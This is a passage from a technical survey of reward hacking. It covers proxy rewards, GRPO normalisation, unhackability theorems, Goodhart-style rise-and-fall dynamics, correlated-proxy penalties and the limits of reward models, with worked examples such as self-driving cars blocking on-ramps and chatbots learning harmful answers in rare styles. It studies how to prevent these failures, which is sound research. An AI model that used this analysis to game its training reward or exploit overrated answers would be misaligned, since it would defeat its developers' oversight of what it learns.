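Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.3 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. The same reversal happens for any mix that gives the best answer between 10% and 50% of the time.

Best-of-n selection avoids the problem. It samples n answers to a prompt from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching them doesn't change the choice if the stretch preserves their order and creates no new ties. The stretch can even differ by prompt. In the earlier example with starting probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%, best-of-4 returns the best answer 18.5% of the time, the mediocre one 77.4% and the bad one 4.1%, whether the rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1 or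 100, 0.1 and 0.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.5, the true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 lead to probabilities of 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. The proxy leads to 10.4%, 12.7% and 76.9%. Its low score for the middle answer makes both the best and the worst answers more likely.

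The gaps can also change the unpenalised optimum if the agent doesn't fully control the outcome. Suppose one action always leads to the middle outcome, and another leads to the best outcome 40% of the time and the worst 60%. The safe action has the higher expected true reward (0.5 against 0.4), but the gamble has the higher expected proxy reward (0.4 against 0.1). For this reason, Skalse and colleagues conclude that knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance.

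Adding up rewards over several steps can cause the same problem even when nothing is random. Three steps worth 0.5 each total 1.5, which beats one step worth 1 followed by two worth 0. If the proxy scores each 0.5 as 0.1 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, the totals become 0.3 and 1, so the second sequence wins. An order-preserving stretch is therefore much safer for a score given to a finished answer than for scores given to the steps of a long task.

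### What GRPO's normalisation removes

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. The constant and the multiplier can differ between prompts because each group contains answers to only one prompt.

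Doubling the rewards therefore no longer weakens the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that with large groups, the penalty's effective weight on the original reward scale is β times the standard deviation of the reward, so the penalty weakens as the answers differ less in reward.

This can greatly magnify a small error. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, with proxy rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, and β is 0.04. The standard penalised optimum gives the first answer 56% of the time. Vojnovic and Yun derive a formula for the policy at which GRPO training would settle, ignoring its limit on the size of updates. For large groups, the formula gives the first answer a probability of 99.96%, and the size of the gap doesn't enter into it. If the proxy has the two answers the wrong way round, the standard objective shifts 6 percentage points towards the worse one, and GRPO shifts almost everything.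 (Their formula also reflects a difference in the penalty: its gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ policy), with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual one.)

When a group has only two answers, the higher reward always becomes an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1. Changing the rewards without changing their order therefore doesn't affect training, but the size of the true gap has no effect either. In a group of three answers with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the proxy rewards are 0, 0.1 and 1, the advantages become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so training now pushes down the probability of the middle answer.

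The invariance applies only to the total reward. When a designer adds several rewards together, rescaling one of them can change which answer scores highest. Suppose one answer passes a yes-or-no check worth 1 and gets 2 from a reward model, while another fails the check and gets 4. The second has the higher total, 4 to 3, but if the reward model's scores were ten times smaller, the first would have the higher total, 1.2 to 0.4. Normalising the totals afterwards can't undo this. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a system for medical questions that puts the component rewards on a common scale before adding them. The system computes the scaling statistics from the model's answers before reinforcement learning and keeps them fixed, because running statistics change quickly early in training.

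### What dividing by the standard deviation introduces

Dividing by the standard deviation also multiplies each prompt's rewards by a different factor. Very easy and very hard questions get extra weight because their rewards have a small standard deviation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias.

When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect can be written exactly for large groups. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that dividing by it makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p. A small gain in p is then weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

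Both objectives are highest when the model always solves every problem, so they share an optimal policy if the model can reach that point. They can still rank other policies differently. Solving each of two problems 60% of the time gives a higher average success rate than always solving one and solving the other 15% of the time (60% against 57.5%), but under the arcsine objective the first policy scores 1.77 and the second 1.97. A model that can't learn to solve everything could therefore end up with a lower average success rate than it could have achieved.

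Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, to estimate the size of the shift. With large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of 8, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The change is smaller at that size because many groups on such problems contain only right or only wrong answers.

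The extra weight can also help. In the same simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the 6,000 prompts reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. Part of this gain may come from faster learning, because the division makes every update at least twice as large at the same learning rate. The prompts also shared no parameters, so progress on one could not reduce success on another.

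Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A constant added to all of a prompt's rewards still cancels, but the scale of the rewards again affects the size of each update and the relative strength of any KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that the reward part of the objective is then, apart from a constant, the ordinary expected reward multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size (a factor of 0.94 for groups of 16).

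Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by answer length. GRPO averages each answer's loss over its tokens, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in one of 1,000. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, removing both divisions stopped wrong answers from growing longer and longer during training, without reducing reasoning performance.

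The effect on accuracy may be small in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% in one run, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two. The difference between the methods is no larger than the variation between runs.

### Random outcomes make the division more harmful

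Dividing by the standard deviation can change the optimum when the correct answer depends on chance. Suppose a model forecasts the probability of an event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when the model forecasts the true probability. All forecasts in a group are scored on the same outcome, and their rewards usually vary more under one outcome than the other, so the division gives the two outcomes unequal weight.

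*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the forecast that training moves towards at each moment when groups are large. This target gives each outcome a probability proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. If an event has a true probability of 70% and the forecasts cluster closely around 70%, their log rewards have a standard deviation about 2.3 times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the target is 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and it continues towards certainty.

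Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that training with GRPO produced overconfident forecasts. On simulated questions that allowed forecasts from 1% to 99%, GRPO ended up forecasting 1% for events with a true probability below half and 99% for the rest. They also trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The average gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation of the rewards and 0.036 when it didn't. Accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%), because it is measured after rounding every forecast to yes or no, which hides the overconfidence.

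Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes or a different scoring rule, the distortion can flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes instead of causing overconfidence. In their training runs on real events, the division again made the probabilities worse and left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged.

### Which distortions are safe under which objective

The table below assumes that outcomes don't depend on chance and that, except in the row on steps, each finished answer gets one reward. The GRPO column is for advantages divided by the standard deviation.

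| Distortion | Best policy, no penalty | Ordering of all policies | Optimum with a KL penalty, fixed β | Best-of-n choice | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positive factor everywhere | Same | Same | Changes, as if β were different | Same | Same |
| Same constant for every answer | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Constant that differs by prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
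| Positive factor that differs by prompt | Same, if the model can do its best on every prompt | Can change | Changes, as if each prompt had its own β | Same | Same |
| Constant for every step, when length varies | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Stretch that keeps the order but not the relative gaps | Same | Can change | Changes | Same | Change, except in groups of two |

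## Rewards that leave out part of the goal or only correlate with it

A proxy can correctly score everything it measures and still leave out something the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose all three rooms matter equally, but the proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen. Can training on this proxy make the house dirtier?

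They call a pair of rewards unhackable if the two never rank two policies in opposite orders. One reward may still rank two policies equally when the other ranks one higher. The table applies this test to four versions of the example, assuming for now that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The last column gives the most true reward the robot could lose by following a policy that is optimal under the proxy.

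| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Largest regret at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 0 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 0 |

Leaving out only the kitchen is safe in this sense. Any switch that raises the proxy gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the true reward cannot fall. Leaving out the bedroom as well is unsafe, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

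Treating unequal rooms as equal works as long as any two rooms together are worth more than any one room. It fails when the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5.

An unhackable proxy protects against the policy getting worse during training, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the optimal policy or lead to a good one. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, so it may settle on a policy with a regret of 1. Conversely, the proxy in the last row is hackable, but its only optimal policy is to clean all three rooms, which is also best under the true reward.

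### Random choices make almost every proxy hackable

The first proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning the attic 10% of the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.1 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with almost any proxy. Their proof uses a policy's visit counts. Each one is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the visit counts. For the robot, the relevant visit counts are the probabilities of cleaning the three rooms.

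Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time. It can then change the three probabilities slightly in any direction. If it cleans the attic 1 percentage point more often and the kitchen 2 points less often, the proxy rises by 0.01 and the true reward falls by 0.01. For any two linear functions, some such change raises one and lowers the other, unless one of them is constant or both increase in exactly the same directions.

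The theorem therefore applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must either be equivalent, so that both rank all the policies identically, or include a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same value. For a single prompt, as the previous section showed, equivalent rewards can differ only by positive scaling and a constant shift.

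Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the optimum still contains an open set. For example, a robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 99% of the time earns 1.99 under the proxy, which ignores the kitchen, and 2.99 under the true reward. If it instead always cleans the attic and bedroom but cleans the kitchen only half the time, its proxy reward rises to 2 and its true reward falls to 2.5. Nearly deterministic policies have the same problem.

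A real language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than possible answers, so its policies might not contain an open set, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the three answers from the first section have true rewards of 1 (best), 0.8 (mediocre) and −1 (bad), and the proxy gives 1 to the best answer and 0 to the others. If the available policies are "always the best answer" and every mix of the other two answers, the pair of rewards is unhackable. Adding a policy that gives the best and bad answers equally often makes the pair hackable, because that policy scores higher than "always mediocre" under the proxy (0.5 versus 0) but lower under the true reward (0 versus 0.8).

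*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to errors in a world model, an agent's learned model of how its environment responds to actions. Expected reward isn't linear in such a model, so the proof compares the directions in which small policy changes raise expected reward under the model and in the real environment. Unless those directions agree everywhere, some small change raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

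### Safe proxies for a finite list of policies

A developer who picks one of ten finished models by its proxy score is choosing from a finite set. Skalse and colleagues show that in this finite case, for any true reward, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

The idea is to change the true reward gradually towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, and to stop at the first tie. Suppose a robot must clean exactly one room, and the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and a third room 3. Lowering the bedroom's reward to 1 ties it with the attic without reversing any ranking, but lowering it further would rank the attic above the bedroom.

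*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot can only clean the attic 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. Any positive reward for the attic gives the true ordering, any negative reward reverses it, and a reward of zero ties all three policies. No other ordering is possible. The same is true of any set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line.

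The proxy with the lowered bedroom reward is a simplification, Skalse and colleagues' term for a proxy that turns some true differences into ties, keeps all the true ties and reverses no rankings. The robot proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable but not a simplification, because it gives different rewards to cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, which are equally good under the true reward. A non-trivial simplification exists for any finite set of policies that have no ties under the true reward and whose visit counts don't all lie on one line. With many ties it may not exist, because the proxy has to preserve them all.

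These are existence results. To check a particular proxy, the developer would have to know the true ordering of the ten models, and could then pick the best one without the proxy.

### Weaker requirements

Skalse and colleagues concede that their cautious definition is arguably too strict. A very good policy with a low proxy reward is not a danger if training is unlikely to pass through it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change during training.

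One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for world models by counting a reversal only if one policy is better than the other by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. The same approach works for rewards. If every policy's proxy value is within 0.05 of its true value, a reversal of more than 0.05 under both rewards is impossible, because the proxy's errors for the two policies would have to add up to more than 0.1. This requires a limit on the proxy's error for every policy, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

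*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a different relaxation, calling a proxy misspecified only if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best policy. By this standard, rewarding all three rooms equally is not misspecified, even when the kitchen is worth 3. Repairing a misspecified proxy may then require correcting only a few transitions that it scores too high. In the paper's method, people compare runs of the proxy-trained policy with runs of a reference policy. The method uses these comparisons to learn a correction to the proxy, at first favouring lowering the rejected run's score over raising the preferred run's score. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a whole reward function from preferences, and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

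Laidlaw and colleagues set a weaker requirement for a proxy. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs only if training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the initial policy.

### How a proxy can help first and hurt later

Suppose a designer wants answers that are both clear and correct, but the proxy measures only the quality of the writing.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Starting probability |
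|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 0.8 | 1 | 30% |
| Polished but wrong | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The average true reward is the probability of the clear and correct answer, which starts at 0.30. Best-of-n selection by proxy score raises this probability to 0.53 at n = 4, but the probability then falls to 0.41 at n = 8 and 0.19 at n = 16, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. At small n, selection mostly replaces poor answers with correct ones. As n grows, few poor answers remain, and selection mostly replaces correct answers with polished wrong ones.

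This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains it geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies form a shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. With three answers, the shape is a triangle with one corner per answer. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

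From the starting point, that direction takes probability from the poor answer and gives twice as much of it to the polished answer as to the correct one. The path reaches the edge of the triangle when the poor answer has a probability of 0 and the other two have 0.50 each. By then the true reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.50. From there the only way to raise the proxy is to move along the edge towards the polished answer, which lowers the true reward to 0.

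The likelihood of such a turn depends on the angle between the two rewards. For one prompt, this is the angle between the two lists of three scores after each list's average is subtracted from its scores. In longer tasks, a projection also removes other differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, such as potential-based shaping. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way, and in this example it is about 71°. If the angle is below 90°, the first stretch of the path always raises the true reward, but the direction changes at every later edge or face, and the new direction may lower it.

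Karwowski and colleagues tested many small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems, with proxies at various distances from randomly chosen true rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

### Stopping before the turn

A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop training before any true reward within that angle would start to fall. The designer stops when the gain in proxy reward, per unit of distance moved in visit counts, drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. On the first stretch in the example, this gain equals the vector's length. Along the edge it is 0.19 times that length, which is below the threshold of sin 71° = 0.95, so training stops at the corner of the path, where the true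 reward is 0.50.

The stopping rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop if even one possible true reward would fall, although most others might still be rising. For example, if the polished answer had been the best one, stopping at 50% would have been a mistake.

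It is also unclear whether a designer could know the angle. In the comments on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the paper of the same name, John Wentworth argued that a proxy that is approximately right everywhere does little harm, since optimising it loses at most twice the approximation error. He attributed the familiar disasters to proxies that are right about ordinary behaviour but completely wrong about something new, such as a British bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards that look close on familiar behaviour may have a large angle between them. Another commenter doubted that training a language model resembles moving straight through the space of visit counts.

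### Does the true reward turn only once?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem about how the true reward changes under methods that choose among a model's answers without retraining it. As best-of-n uses more samples, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem also covers a variant with a random number of samples and the optimum under a KL penalty as the penalty weakens. If the true reward rises to a single peak, a developer can find the best setting by trying a few values.

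They state this conclusion for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose 0.1% of the answers in the example are excellent and have even higher proxy scores than the polished wrong ones, whose share drops to 9.9%. The true reward under best-of-n then rises to 0.53 at n = 4, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The conclusion holds for these methods if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, as it does in the original three-answer example.

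Khalaf and colleagues also derive conditions for locating the peak in true reward. One of their methods, soft best-of-n, samples n answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. Its true reward peaks when the proxy and true rewards have zero covariance across the answers it picks. The same calculation works for the KL-penalised optimum. In the example, the true reward peaks at 0.56 when β is about 0.31. When β is 0.1, the true reward is 0.29, slightly lower than with no optimisation.

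Finding the peak requires true scores for a sample of answers. One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with the relationship between the proxy and the true reward reversed among the highest-scoring answers. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. A second experiment used small reward models trained on noisy preferences from a larger one. Tuning again avoided the fall in true reward where there was one. For proxies that disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best setting left the original language model unchanged.

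### Proxies that correlate with the true reward on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy can be ordinary human driving, or a language model before reinforcement learning. This definition reflects how designers choose proxies. For example, a traffic engineer might reward average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. An r-correlated proxy can still be completely wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows.

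Maximising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the two are highly correlated. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.72 under the starting policy, but maximising the proxy lowers the true reward from 0.30 to 0. In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved fast while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The correlation does limit how much harm a small change can do. Write σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Then

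true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where the gains are relative to the base policy. The χ² divergence is the new policy's average of (new visit frequency / base visit frequency) − 1.

The proof rescales the proxy to have a standard deviation of 1, then splits it into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most this variance's square root times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come with a gain in true reward.

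For best-of-4 in the example, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17, and the actual gain is 0.23. For best-of-16, the lower bound is negative, and the true reward falls. The bound applies only to policies that only do things the base policy sometimes does, and it doesn't guarantee that an improvement exists.

Maximising the right-hand side is equivalent to maximising the proxy minus a penalty of σ_proxy × √(1 − r²) × √χ². This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. It grows with the ratio of the two frequencies rather than its logarithm, so it penalises behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more heavily. It also compares how often the policies reach each state, not only what they do there. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the actions chosen but eventually moved patients' glucose levels far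 outside the healthy range. The second difference disappears for a language model that gives one answer per prompt.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
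| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty always ended with less true reward than the base policy, although every proxy was correlated with the true reward at the start. The χ² penalty on visits helped most in glucose control and on the grid. For the language model, its advantage over the KL penalty (0.13) is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27). The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, which could also be hacked with enough training. The experiments also used the true reward to choose each penalty weight, which a designer usually can't do.

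### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. If the proxy is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and P is its average under the new policy, the worst-case gain in true reward is

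σ_true × [r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)].

Subtracting P² removes the penalty for changes that only follow the proxy. Suppose a new policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by 1 + k × (rescaled proxy score). Its true gain is k × r × σ_true whichever correlated reward is the true one, so the penalty is zero. In the example, k can be at most 1.24, because the probability of a poor answer is then zero. The policy with k = 1.24 gives the correct answer 71% of the time and is the best worst-case policy.

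The next table compares the methods on the three answers. Best-of-n and the KL penalty run at their best settings, which a designer could find only with true scores. Early stopping uses the correct angle, and the last two methods use the correct correlation.

| Method | Clear and correct | Polished but wrong | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Maximising the proxy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
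| Early stopping | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Best-of-4 | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.31 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| χ² penalty | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Worst-case method | 71% | 29% | 0% |

Because the KL-penalised optimum depends exponentially on the proxy score, it reaches a high share of polished wrong answers while some poor answers remain.

In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case rewards than the χ² penalty, and competitive true rewards. The worst-case advantage is expected, because their method maximises worst-case reward. They had to leave some behaviour out of the evaluation, because a correlation measured under the base policy doesn't limit the reward for actions that policy never takes, so the worst case for those actions is arbitrarily bad.

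Both methods use a network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the base policy does. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly, the policy from the χ² method spent less time on behaviour that the base policy never showed, and its worst-case reward improved. Part of the χ² method's original weakness therefore came from poor estimates of the penalty.

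## Learned reward models with a small average error

Designers train a reward model to score everything they care about, so its errors are typically small inaccuracies in the score rather than the result of leaving out a goal. The harm from these errors depends on whether they are small on every answer or only on average.

### A small error on every answer

Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every answer, and training finds the answer with the highest proxy score. Then

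true(chosen) ≥ proxy(chosen) − ε ≥ proxy(best) − ε ≥ true(best) − 2ε,

where "best" is the answer with the highest true reward. The middle step holds because the chosen answer has the highest proxy score. The policy therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss can be that large: if two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the proxy can score both at 0.9, and training may settle on the worse one.

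If the best answer's true reward exceeds every other answer's by more than 2ε, it also has the highest proxy score, and the optimal policy doesn't change. In the example from the first section, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, any proxy with errors below 0.1 still gives the best answer the highest score. Errors of up to 0.15 could put the mediocre answer first, which would lower the true reward by 0.2, but they could not put the bad answer first.

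The argument also works with a KL penalty, because a policy's penalty is the same under both rewards. The policy that is optimal under the proxy may differ from the one that is optimal under the true reward, but its true reward minus the penalty is at most 2ε below the maximum.

In a task with many steps, an error of up to ε per step adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ) after discounting, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the regret is at most 2% of that.

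Only two errors matter in this derivation: scoring the best answer too low and scoring the chosen answer too high. A score that is far too low does no harm if the best policy never gives that answer. Slightly misjudging the value of good answers therefore does little harm, but giving a worthless answer a high score can do a lot. When a reward model has little information about an answer, scoring it too low is safer than scoring it too high.

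### A small error on average

Nobody can check a reward model on every answer. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers fit it to a sample of comparisons, choosing the parameters that make the annotators' choices most probable on average. They then test it on more comparisons of the same kind. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of containing it.

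In the three-answer example, suppose that 1 answer in 100,000 is a bad one in an unusual style. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model scores it at 2 and scores all other answers correctly. The average error is 3/100,000 = 0.00003, yet the policy that maximises the proxy always gives this answer and earns −1, the lowest possible true reward.

A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The table gives the penalised optimum for several values of β.

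| β | Share of the overrated answer | True reward | True reward if the proxy had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 65% | −0.34 | 0.88 |
| 0.04 | about 100% | −1.00 | 0.99 |

A developer who lowered β from 0.5 to 0.2 would see the true reward improve, and the test error would give them no reason to avoid lowering β further to 0.1.

Real training may never reach this optimum. Best-of-16 selection would sample the overrated answer only 0.016% of the time, and a policy gradient method can't reinforce an answer it never samples. But in a neural network, raising the probability of similar answers can make the overrated one more likely before the model has produced it.

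### How much the training data must cover

The harm depends on how far the new policy moves from the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's expected proxy reward and its expected true reward:

gap ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root mean square error on the training data.

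Here χ² is the χ² divergence of the new policy's answers from the reward model's training answers. The first factor is the coverage coefficient. In the example, the root mean square error is 0.0095. For the policy that always gives the overrated answer, the coverage coefficient is √100,000 ≈ 316, so the bound is 3.0, which equals the actual gap. A policy that gives no answer more than ten times as often as it appears in the training data has a coefficient of at most √10, so its gap is at most 0.03.

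A change in the prompts also affects the coefficient. Tang and colleagues show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers. If 1% of the labelled prompts are medical but 10% of users' prompts are, the factor for prompts is 1.35. Changes in the policy can easily have a much larger effect. The bound requires that any answer the new policy might give has some chance of appearing in the training data. It also depends on the error relative to the true reward, which preference labels don't reveal directly.

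Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) ask when a small average error guarantees low regret. They measure the error as a fraction of the range of rewards, and regret as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies' values. For a given error ε and regret L, they call a data distribution safe if fully optimizing any reward model with an average error of at most ε produces a policy with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise.

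Their positive result is that any distribution is safe for a small enough ε if it includes every action in every state. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of policy values / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest state and action) × L.

They also show that this threshold can't be improved by more than a factor of √2.

The case of a single prompt shows why the guarantee depends on the probability of the rarest answer. If the proxy's optimal answer is worse than the best one by d, the proxy must overrate that answer, underrate the best one, or both, by a total of at least d. If every answer has a probability of at least m in the data, this adds at least m × d to the average error ε, so the regret d is at most ε/m. In the example, m is 1/100,000, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.2 would require an average error below 0.000002. For a language model, the requirement is impossible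 to meet in practice, because an answer of 100 tokens that each had a probability of one half would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

The negative result applies to a fixed bound ε on the average error. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a combined probability below ε in the data. A reward model can then give the maximum reward to those pairs and be exact everywhere else. Its average error is below ε, but the high-regret policy is optimal under it.

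Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as another language or a cat emoji in place of every space, and some will be very rare in the training data. If the reward model overrates one of these rare styles, the chatbot can learn to give harmful answers in it. More data with the same variety of styles may not help. With 101 styles that have no answers in common, at least one must make up less than 1% of any dataset, so no data distribution is safe for an error of 1%.

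These are worst-case results, so they don't show how likely training is to produce the harmful reward model. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in English may well penalise them in the emoji style too. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They offer their results as a possible explanation of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

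One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, so that the labels cover its current behavior. Errors in the labels themselves then limit how well the learner can do. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that gets a label from each of M sources in each of K rounds. For each source, the probability of preferring one run to another differs from the ideal by a total of at most ω over all rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their method's total regret grows as √(K/M) + ω, so adding sources reduces only the first term. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50, and a bias of one percentage point per round makes the second term 100. They also prove that no method can avoid the dependence on ω. An algorithm that treats the labels as unbiased can do much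 worse, with regret of order ω√K.

### Covering features instead of answers

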